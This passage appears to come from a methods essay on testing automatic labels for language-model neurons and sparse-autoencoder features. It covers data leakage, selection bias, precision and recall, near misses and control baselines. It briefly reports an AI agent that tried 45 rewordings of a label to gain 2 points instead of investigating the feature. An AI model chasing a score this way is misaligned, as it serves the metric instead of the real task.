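Splitting the excerpts into a source set and a test set doesn't help if the same text is in both. Web pages repeat licence terms, cookie notices and news agency stories word for word, and two excerpts from one article tend to share names and topics. If 30 of the 100 firings in the earlier test were copies of source excerpts, the list of 20 words would cover all 30. At the old rate of 12 percent, it would also cover about eight of the other 70. The list's recall would rise from 12 to 38 percent, though the label would be no better.

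*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how their group, Transluce, labeled every neuron in the feedforward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. One of the excerpts it includes for a neuron in the last layer is a notice that shareholders will be able to get a free copy of a document filed with the US securities regulator. Companies use nearly the same wording in many merger announcements, so a random split could easily put one version of the notice among the source excerpts and another in the test.

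Shared formatting can have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues put the same 30-token chat header before each piece of web text, and their chat excerpts begin with it too. A neuron's activations on the header are the same every time, because the model processes text from left to right and nothing comes before the header. A label that describes the neuron's response to the header therefore gets credit for that same response again in every test excerpt, unless the scorer leaves out the header tokens.

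The simplest precaution is to split the text by document before choosing any excerpts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. It also uses the articles for writing labels to set the boundaries between weak and strong activations. Splitting by article doesn't catch a story that two websites published, so a tester should also search for long runs of words that occur in both sets and remove the copy from the test set.

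### Revising the label after seeing test errors

A test set is no longer clean once someone uses its results to revise the label. Suppose the judge reads "plural nouns" and wrongly predicts that a feature will fire on "trousers". The explainer changes the label to "plural nouns other than 'trousers'", and the score on that test set goes up. But the new label may be no better than the old one on "scissors" or "glasses", because the revision only adds an exception for one word.

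Defenders of the phlogiston theory made a similar repair. The theory held that burning substances give off phlogiston, and when some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Peter Lipton argues that an author is tempted to fudge a theory in this way when fitting it to known data, but has no opportunity to do so when the theory predicts the data successfully.

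Statisticians call the more general problem overfitting. One can nearly always find a complicated curve that goes through every point on a graph, but it follows the errors in the data and predicts new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober use a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to decide when extra complexity is worthwhile:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Each exception in a label is rather like a parameter, but nobody knows how to count parameters in an English sentence. Testing the label on new excerpts is more practical, since exceptions that merely record old errors won't help there.

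Revising a label is legitimate. Bills and colleagues designed a pipeline for it, and a label corrected several times may well be better than a first draft. But the tester has to treat any excerpt that influenced a revision as a source excerpt, even if the label's author promises to ignore it. Giere grants that in principle only the use of a result matters, not knowledge of it, but adds that it is very hard to be confident that a known result had no influence.

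Choi and colleagues kept their test separate by dividing their text into training, validation and test sets of equal size. A human expert read training excerpts for 100 neurons, wrote labels, and could revise them to raise their validation scores. The expert tried about three labels per neuron, and only the best one was scored on the test set. The average simulation scores there were 0.55 for the human labels and 0.61 for the automatic ones. Neither average is inflated by fitting labels to the test set's peculiarities.

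### Choosing the best of many labels

Selection can cause the same problem even if nobody edits a word. Suppose that an explainer writes ten labels for a feature, all of them useless, so that a judge who follows any of them is right half the time. We test each label on ten examples. The probability that a particular label gets at least eight right is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.055

The numbers on top are the ways to get exactly eight, nine and ten right. If the labels succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them reaches eight is

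1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ = 0.43

If ten labels do no better than coin flips, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one will get eight or more of ten examples right. With 25 labels, the chance is 75 percent. On ten new examples, the label with the best score would get five right on average. Labels for the same feature usually resemble each other, so the real risk is smaller than these figures, but the best score will still tend to be too high.

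Mayo discusses a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found some strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who picks out the strong correlations after seeing the results has not tested them severely.

Choi and colleagues deliberately select among candidate labels. For each neuron, their explainer writes 25 candidates from the training excerpts. They rank these by simulation on 25 validation excerpts, the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones, and keep the top candidate. Scores can vary widely. For the neuron with the shareholder notice, five of the candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86.

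The winning label, which scored 0.86, is 'word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB"' followed by three more fragments, one of them Cyrillic. It looks like a list of things the explainer saw. A charitable judge could infer that the neuron responds to the letters "ab" inside words, which would be a real claim about the input, while a strict judge would predict firings only on the listed fragments. The score alone isn't enough to tell which way the judge read the label, so an author who means the general pattern should write that instead.

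Choi and colleagues mostly report scores from the validation set, which they had already used to pick the winners. They acknowledge that this could inflate the scores, so they compared validation and test scores for 100 random neurons. The two differed by only 0.04 on average and were highly correlated. Selecting among 25 candidates therefore seems to have done little harm here, much less than in the coin-flip example, and a gap between 0.01 and 0.86 on 25 excerpts is hard to produce by luck.

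Testing every winner would still have been better. Choi and colleagues say they didn't because it would have taken an estimated 116 hours of GPU time. But the simulations for their database took 2,891 hours, so the full test would have added about 4 percent. For anyone labeling a few dozen features, the extra time is negligible.

Selection also happens across features. When a paper prints the ten best-scoring labels out of thousands, their high scores are partly due to luck, even if each feature had only one label. Those labels need a second test as much as Transluce's winners do.

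### New excerpts chosen in the same way

A test can avoid all of these leaks and still be weak. Giere imagines that another physicist, Biot, repeats Fresnel's calculation for a straight edge and persuades Arago to measure the pattern again. The measurement is new, and nobody used it to build the model. But physicists already knew what pattern a straight edge produces, so the prediction would come true whether or not Fresnel's theory was right. New data test a hypothesis severely only if some rival hypothesis leads us to expect a different result.

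Testing a label on new excerpts leaves the same problem if they are selected the same way as the excerpts that produced it. Choi and colleagues' explainer reads the training-set excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, and most of their test excerpts are those that activate it most strongly in another set. They note that their labels may not describe a neuron's weaker activations. They also found neurons with "bible" labels that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

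How a program cuts the excerpts can also affect the test. Chen found that in 91 percent of the firing examples stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the program had cut a short window around it. New examples from the same program would have the same pattern. Chen trained a small judge on such excerpts, and its score fell by 63 percent on ordinary text cut at random places. Large language models showed no clear sign of relying on the marked token's position, though only a few examples could have revealed such reliance.

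The philosopher Mario Alai proposes a stricter standard than use-novelty. The new evidence should also be improbable beforehand and different in kind from the data behind the theory. For feature F1655 in *ScopeSAE*, the strongest excerpts from another million documents would probably contain "impose" and "enforce" again, so both the label "enforcing or imposing rules" and a bare list of those words would pass. Random excerpts where the feature is inactive wouldn't separate the two labels either, since few of them are about rules. A sentence such as "The council fined every shop that stayed open" would separate them, because it describes enforcement without using any of the listed words.

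## Test the label on text written from it and on near misses

Randomly drawn excerpts would almost never include a sentence like the one about the council's fines, so a tester has to write or search for such sentences. Huang and colleagues did both in their audit of OpenAI's neuron labels. They took each label to mean that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and nothing else, and looked for exceptions of both kinds.

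### Decide what fits the label before testing it

Huang and colleagues treat a label's meaning as a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "the year before 2002" and an endless number of other phrases, so a test can use only a sample, such as the four numbers. Because "between" can include or exclude the endpoints, they had to choose. They included them, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations".

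Other labels are much less specific. Over 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" is vague in the same way. If the neuron fires on "oven", someone defending this label can say that ovens are related to pizza. If it doesn't fire on "lasagne", they can say that lasagne isn't related closely enough. No result counts against the label if its reader can decide what is related after seeing the result.

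A tester can prevent this by sorting the test texts into matches, non-matches and borderline cases before measuring any activations, then scoring the label twice, with the borderline cases counted first as non-matches and then as matches. Suppose the feature fires on 11 of 12 clear matches but only 2 of 8 borderline cases. The label is then correct for about 92 percent of the texts it covers on the first count and 65 percent (13 of 20) on the second. A gap this wide means the label needs better wording. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, so vagueness is unlikely to explain the errors they found.

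They also suggest that a formal notation might serve better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tried a compromise. The explainer must choose an exact string, all the forms of one word, or a category of meaning such as colours. It can also restrict a label to a context, so that colour words in political text include "Green Party" but not "green apple". On features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. The notation removes the ambiguity in "color-related words", which could mean forms of the word "color" or the names of colours, but the judge still has to decide whether "transparent" names a colour.

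### Precision and recall

For each label, Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. If the neuron doesn't fire on one of these phrases, the label wrongly predicts a firing. They then searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron does fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fits the label. If a string doesn't fit, the label fails to predict a firing. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters in a token, so they used a simple program for labels about spelling.

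Two fractions summarize the results:

precision = matching texts on which the feature fires / all matching texts

recall = matching texts on which the feature fires / all texts on which the feature fires

Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why a test needs both fractions. They imagine an image-model neuron that fires only on pets, and test four labels on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

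| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", and recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal".

Text written from a label measures only the label's precision, so this test can miss a label that restates the activation pattern. If a feature fires on plural nouns but its label lists only "dogs" and "teachers", the feature will still fire on every sentence written from that label. Showing that the label is just a list of examples requires searching for text where the feature fires but the label doesn't apply.

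Some papers use precision and recall the other way round. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) treats the feature as a detector for the concept in its label, so a firing on unrelated text lowers precision in its terms but recall in Huang and colleagues' terms.

### What the audit found

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Although these neurons were among OpenAI's best explained, more than a third of the sentences written to match their labels failed to make them fire. When they paired labels with neurons at random, F1 fell to zero, so the real labels do contain information about their neurons.

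Their examples include errors of both kinds:

| Label | Fires, as predicted | Silent on a match | Fires outside the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | In a sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | In a sentence about a doorknob |

Huang and colleagues calculated recall over a test set that mixes written sentences with firings from the corpus, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of all natural firings that a label covers.

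They also tested whether a label might describe a group of neurons better than a single one. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons with similar labels, and F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But a classifier trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons rather than from choosing ones with similar labels.

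The correlation between a label's F1 and its original simulation score was −0.1. This shows that picking the labels with the highest scores doesn't get rid of inaccurate ones. But all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range, so a label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

Puri and colleagues found something similar without restricting the range. They tested about 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using labels that Choi and colleagues had written. Compared with the rest, the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better on text written from the labels, and their strong activations fell on unrelated text more often.

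### Why random text misses broad labels

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate label can get a perfect simulation score with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten excerpts per neuron. Five had the neuron's strongest activations, so they would all contain "2000". The other five were random, and only an excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If 0.1 percent of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

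1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ = 0.005

or about half a percent. With ten random silent sentences, the number that van der Ben and colleagues use for detection, the chance is 1 percent. With the 100 that Paulo and colleagues use, it is 9.5 percent. A tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95 percent chance of finding a single "2001". If the tester writes sentences from the label instead, about half will contain "2001" and precision will come out at about 0.5.

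The label's precision on ordinary text can differ from that figure. If "2000" is ten times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, the neuron will fire on 10 out of 11 matches, a precision of 91 percent. This second figure shows how often the label will mislead someone who uses it to read ordinary text. The written test gives rare cases as much weight as common ones, so it is better for checking whether the label covers the right cases.

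Random test sets also hide errors because they contain far too many firings. Take a feature that fires on one text in 1,000, and a judge who uses its label to accept 90 percent of the firing texts and, by mistake, 1 percent of the silent ones. The balanced accuracy is

½ × (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.945

which looks excellent. But 100,000 ordinary texts contain 100 firing texts and 99,900 silent ones. The judge accepts 90 of the former and 999 of the latter, so the share of accepted texts on which the feature really fires is

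90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083

More than nine out of ten predicted firings are wrong. On a test set with 100 texts of each kind, the same judge would accept 90 firing texts and about one silent text, so its precision would appear to be 99 percent.

Even a perfect record on the 100 silent texts would not show that the judge is precise on ordinary text. A judge who wrongly accepts 3 percent of silent texts has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them, but would have a precision of only 3 percent on ordinary text. To reach 90 percent precision on a feature this rare, the judge can wrongly accept at most about one silent text in 10,000. Balanced accuracy can show that a label is related to its feature, but for a rare feature it is very little help in deciding whether to believe the label when it predicts a firing.

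### Near misses

A near miss is a text just outside the label, so a firing on it counts against the label. The most useful near misses change one property at a time, because a wrong prediction then suggests what the feature responds to instead. Here are some tests for the label "plural nouns", with one unusual match at the top:

| Text | Prediction | If the prediction is wrong, the feature may respond to |
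|---|---|---|
| The geese slept. | Fires | Words ending in "-s" |
| The goose slept. | Silent | Nouns in general, or birds |
| She walks home. | Silent | Words ending in "-s" |
| The team disagreed. | Silent | Groups, whatever the grammar |

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 write tests of this kind and revise labels based on the results. One feature in Qwen3-4b was labeled as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". That label was too broad, because the feature responded to "can't" but stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2b, had a label about code that stops parallel processes from interfering with each other, especially constructs called locks. The near miss "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate this feature, which counts against the explanation that it responds to the word "lock".

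Researchers can also look for near misses in natural text. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that resemble the ones on which a feature fires but on which it stays inactive. For EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a sentence about a bus stop would be such a near miss, and the label "the word 'stop'" would wrongly predict that the feature fires on it. Ma and colleagues report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also break labels into components, so that one label can describe a feature with several unrelated triggers. They revise the labels repeatedly, exploring alternative revisions as branches of a tree.

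The same research group later used written counterexamples to challenge a bolder claim, that some SAE features represent reasoning. Other researchers had inferred this from features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) added to ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features.

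They then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 features that had resisted this treatment. It wrote text that imitates the style of reasoning but contains none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". It also paraphrased real reasoning to remove the typical phrasing. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

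These strict thresholds make the individual counterexamples convincing, and the results refute the claim that any of these features fires on all reasoning and nothing else. But a search for failures doesn't measure how common they are, so the results don't give precision or recall. A feature that tracks reasoning 95 percent of the time could also fail if a capable model had ten rounds to find counterexamples. A tester who uses a model to search for counterexamples should therefore report them separately, and calculate precision from matches that someone wrote without knowing the feature's responses.

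### Scores that average over written text

Some methods use written text but don't calculate precision. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, introduced a method called SASC, short for "Summarize and Score". A language model reads the short phrases that most strongly activate a feature and proposes five labels. For each label it writes 20 sentences, ten related to the label and ten unrelated. The score is

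(average activation on related sentences − average activation on unrelated ones) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation on a body of ordinary text. SASC keeps the label with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial functions with known correct labels, such as "related to math". It recovered 88 percent of the labels, compared with 75 percent when they summarized the phrases without the scoring step. This is good evidence that text written from candidate labels helps choose among them. But each artificial function measured how similar a text was to a topic, so text written from an approximately correct label would still produce fairly high values. Many SAE features would respond much less to such text.

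An average can also hide a high failure rate. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one text in 1,000 and zero on the rest, so that σ is about 0.316. If only one of the ten related sentences makes it fire, the label was wrong about the other nine. The average activation on the ten sentences is still 1, so the score is 1 / 0.316, or about 3.2 standard deviations, which looks like a strong effect.

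*SAEExplainer* trains an explainer to write labels that can be used to generate sentences that activate the feature. Each label's reward depends on the highest activation that any of its sentences produces, so one success is enough, and this favours labels that name the exact triggers. The paper's showcase label for one feature in Gemma-2-9b names the Dart programming language, a particular file, and several code terms. The sentence written from it includes most of these names and produced an activation of 136, compared with the feature's listed maximum of 81. The sentence written from Neuronpedia's label, which mentions coding syntax and web development, had an activation of zero. The new label is clearly better at producing a firing, but a list of trigger words would succeed in the same way. Only a search for firings that the label doesn't cover can show whether it describes more than its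 triggers.

Han and colleagues instead measure the share of sentences written from a label that reach half of the feature's strongest known activation. They compared this share with ordinary simulation scores for labels that GPT-5 had written by Neuronpedia's method. Across 12 layers in three models, with ten features from each layer, the average simulation correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, while the share of successful sentences ranged from 9 to 75 percent. With the same measure, *SAEExplainer* reports 16 to 38 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels. These labels predict activations on existing text moderately well, but they are often too imprecise to help someone write new text that strongly activates the feature. Some of the failed sentences may still have activated the feature weakly, since any activation below the halfway threshold counts as a failure.

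### Does written text resemble natural text?

A feature's failure to fire on text written by a language model would prove little about its label if that text were unlike the feature's normal input. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, but no label, and had it write ten similar texts. Human raters then compared some of the texts that had failed to activate the feature with real excerpts that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83 percent for real excerpts themselves.

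Poor writing therefore explains few of these failures. The feature might still depend on something the raters didn't notice, but then a label that mentions only what people notice is incomplete. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the texts written to resemble their examples. Tian and colleagues regard this as a defect of the features, not of their labels, but either way, a label tested as an input claim predicts firings that don't happen. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the written texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

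The objection is stronger for context. Tian and colleagues found that many features no longer fire on their own excerpts once the surrounding text is cut to ten tokens on each side. They excluded every feature that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its shortened excerpts. A short test sentence can also fail to activate a feature because it has too little context. A tester can check for this by putting the matching phrase into a long natural passage, or by changing one word in a passage where the feature is known to fire.

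Puri and colleagues worry that a model told to avoid a concept will write unnatural text, much as people told not to think of pink elephants think of them, so they draw their non-matching texts at random from a natural dataset. Random texts are good for estimating how often the feature fires on unrelated material, but they contain hardly any near misses, which a thorough test also needs.

### When careful labels score badly

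In a 2026 experiment, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a language model agent tools to test its own feature labels by writing matches, near misses and other text that might prove them wrong. For example, when a feature seemed to respond to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent's labels for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B with labels from EleutherAI's Delphi library and from human interpretability researchers, who could also test their own text. The main scores were 82 percent for the agent, 84 percent for Delphi and 58 percent for the human researchers.

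These three numbers measure different things. The human figure is a detection score, while the other two are averages of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still come last on every measure, but their average score is 16 points behind Delphi's, not 26. More importantly, these scores measure how well the model Claude Haiku 4.5 could use each label to sort Delphi's test excerpts, and none of them includes a test on near misses.

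One of the 27 features shows how a more careful label can score lower than a simpler one. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. The human label includes everything Delphi's does, so a judge who applied it correctly should have accepted every excerpt with "so far". The low score must therefore come largely from the judge's difficulty with the more complicated wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this happened often, and that the agent drifted toward labels in Delphi's style because those scored higher. In one case, it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain 2 percentage points without further investigating the feature.

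They suggest that the features may limit how well any short label can do, and call their evidence for this weak. With so few features and one judge, the experiment can't distinguish bad labels from good ones that the judge misapplied. For the "so far" feature, a few written sentences would be more informative than another round of detection. The human label predicts that the feature will fire on "No one has replied thus far" and "our best result to date", while Delphi's label predicts that it won't fire on either. Both labels predict that it won't fire on "so tired" or "far away". Anyone with access to the model can run these four phrases and read the activations, without a judge to interpret either label.

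## Compare the score with controls that should fail

When a test relies on a judge, its score means little until we know what a worthless label would get. On a set of stored fuzzing tests, Chen found that a rule that never reads the label had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.84 for language-model judges and 0.5 for guessing. A tester can detect a high score that doesn't depend on the label by using a control, which means replacing the label with something that ought to fail and scoring it the same way.

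### Shuffled labels

The simplest control gives each feature another feature's label, chosen at random, and leaves the excerpts and the judge unchanged. If shuffled labels still score well, either the judge can find the answers without the right label or the labels are so vague that they fit almost any feature.

Chen tried this on ordinary web text cut at random places. A commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The control shows that nearly all of Jev's score depends on the label, even though a correlation of 0.331 looks low.

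The stored fuzzing tests are much easier to pass without the label. They come from Neuronpedia, where the strongest activation is mostly in the middle of the firing excerpts. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in firing excerpts and almost never in silent ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.98, and a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.97. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks in silent excerpts completely at random, the middle-token rule would still score 0.88.

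The language-model judges showed no clear sign of using the middle-token rule. The small judge that Chen trained is more worrying, because it scored 0.526 on new features from Neuronpedia and the same model trained without any labels still scored 0.438.

The control must go through every step of the test that the real labels go through. When Huang and colleagues added a classifier to their audit, the F1 for randomly paired labels and neurons rose from zero to 0.29, while the F1 for the real pairs rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Comparing the new 0.60 with the old zero would overestimate how much the labels contribute.

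Beating shuffled labels is only a first step. For a feature that fires only on "lasagne", the label "food" would easily beat a random label, and so would a list of words from the source excerpts.

### A list of trigger tokens

A tester can check whether a label adds anything to such a list by scoring the list too. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes two versions that need no judge. The first is a table of each token's highest observed activation. It predicts that activation wherever the token appears in new text, and zero for tokens that aren't in the table. It favours recall because it ignores context. The second also stores the five preceding tokens and predicts a firing only when the whole sequence recurs, which favours precision.

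Take EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text contains "stop" 100 times and the feature fires on 20 of them. Suppose also that only three of those 20 follow a five-token sequence that is already in the second table, and that the judge's reading of the label covers all 20 and wrongly adds two others:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
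| Token table | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Table with five preceding tokens | 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0.91 | 1 | 0.95 |

The label contains information that neither table does. For a fair comparison, the tables should come from the same excerpts that the explainer received. A table built from ten million tokens would contain far more triggers than those excerpts do.

If the list scores as well as the label on held-out excerpts, the test gives no reason to prefer the label. When a feature responds to only a few tokens, the list is the correct claim about its inputs.

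### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A tester can also deliberately make a good label too broad or too narrow. For example, "plural nouns" could become "nouns" or "plural nouns for people". If either altered label scores as high as the original, the test can't show that the original has the right scope.

Oikarinen and colleagues applied this idea to the metrics themselves. In their framework, NeuronEval, testing a label means comparing two lists of numbers. One list gives the feature's activation on each test text, and the other gives how well each text fits the label, according to a person, a model or a labeled dataset. A metric such as correlation or F1 turns the two lists into a score. Tests can also differ in the source of the second list, the texts used, and whether they compare whole texts or single tokens. The framework covers methods from 19 earlier studies, and Oikarinen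 and colleagues used it to compare 18 metrics on equal terms.

Oikarinen and colleagues start from a correct label and change the list of texts that match it in two ways. The missing labels test removes a random half of the matches, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random texts until there are twice as many matches, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric's score should drop both times. To pass, the score must fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for over 90 percent of neurons. They require this on simulated neurons and on real ones from vision and language models.

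Consider a feature that fires on 100 of 100,000 texts:

| Label | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad (adds 100 silent texts) | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Too narrow (misses 50 firing texts) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The broad label is wrong for half the texts it covers, but its balanced accuracy drops by only 0.0005, because the 100 errors are only about 0.1% of the 99,900 texts where the feature is silent. When a label covers twice as many texts as it should, balanced accuracy falls by about half the feature's firing rate.

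Five metrics passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of texts that both fit the label and make the feature fire, divided by the number that do either). Most of the others failed in one direction:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Too lenient toward broad labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a mixture of strongest and random excerpts |
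| Too lenient toward narrow labels | Precision, difference in average activation |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |

The usual metrics for detection, fuzzing and simulation are all in the first row, so they are poor at catching labels that are too broad. The mixture of excerpts alone can contribute a lot to a simulation score. In Chen's analysis of 400 of OpenAI's neurons, predicting the same activation for every token in the five strongest excerpts, and zero everywhere else, scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels.

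Adding random texts is a crude way to broaden a label, since a truly broader label would cover related texts. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost identical results. They consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

The choice of test texts matters as much as the metric. The broad label's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5 if the only silent texts in the test were the 100 that it wrongly covers. A tester who has to report balanced accuracy can therefore make it much more informative by using near misses as the silent texts.

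### Features from a network with random weights

Another control keeps the labeling method but replaces the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One untrained version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. A second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token. A third used the model's own weights from before training.

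They also kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "dogs" had different vectors. They expected labels for this version to do no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on each version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the version with changing token vectors stayed near chance. The results were broadly the same with more SAE training data and different dictionary sizes.

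In the smallest models, features from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token accounts for almost all of the activation. It increased from early to late layers in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, because most of their features responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

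Other studies cited by Heap and colleagues found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, label scores easily distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. In another, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess concepts such as a knight fork, unlike many concepts in language, may not correspond to rare patterns already in the input.

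Some individual features from their appendix show what the average scores conceal:

| Network and layer | Label, shortened | Entropy | Fuzzing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, layer 16 | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Random, layer 12 | The token "ol" in various words | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.96 |
| Trained, layer 20 | Parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.90 |
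| Changing token vectors, layer 0 | A suffix or a word, often an article or preposition | 0.556 | 0.50 |

The label "record" fits its excerpts well. The "ol" label seems wrong, since the excerpts show the feature firing on words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". It may have scored 0.93 because the judge responded to the resemblance among the marked words. Rescoring with shuffled labels would show how much the score depended on the label. "Numbers used as identifiers" looks too broad, because the excerpts include street numbers in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. AUC barely penalizes labels that are too broad.

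### What the random-network result means

A high label score isn't evidence that the model learned the feature, because features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score as high as those from a trained network. An average AUC of 0.9 is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

But this doesn't make labels on random networks false or empty. The "record" feature really does fire on "record", including in excerpts that the explainer didn't see. This is possible because a random network still processes the same token in the same way each time. Heap and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified model, in which an input x is a mixture of a few patterns:

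x = Dz + noise

Here z is a list of numbers, mostly zero, that says how strongly each pattern is present, and D gives each pattern a direction. If a network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE may still find the patterns. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In toy experiments, these steps preserved the patterns and may have made them sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. The changing token vectors remove the patterns from the input, so it makes sense that labels fail in that control.

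A label on a random network can therefore be a good input claim. It makes correct predictions about text beyond its source excerpts, so it isn't a restatement. But because a random network can also yield accurate input claims, an accurate claim doesn't show that training produced the feature. A researcher who wants to show that could compare trained and random features with similar entropy, since the average scores mix single-token features with more abstract ones.

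### Random directions in a trained network

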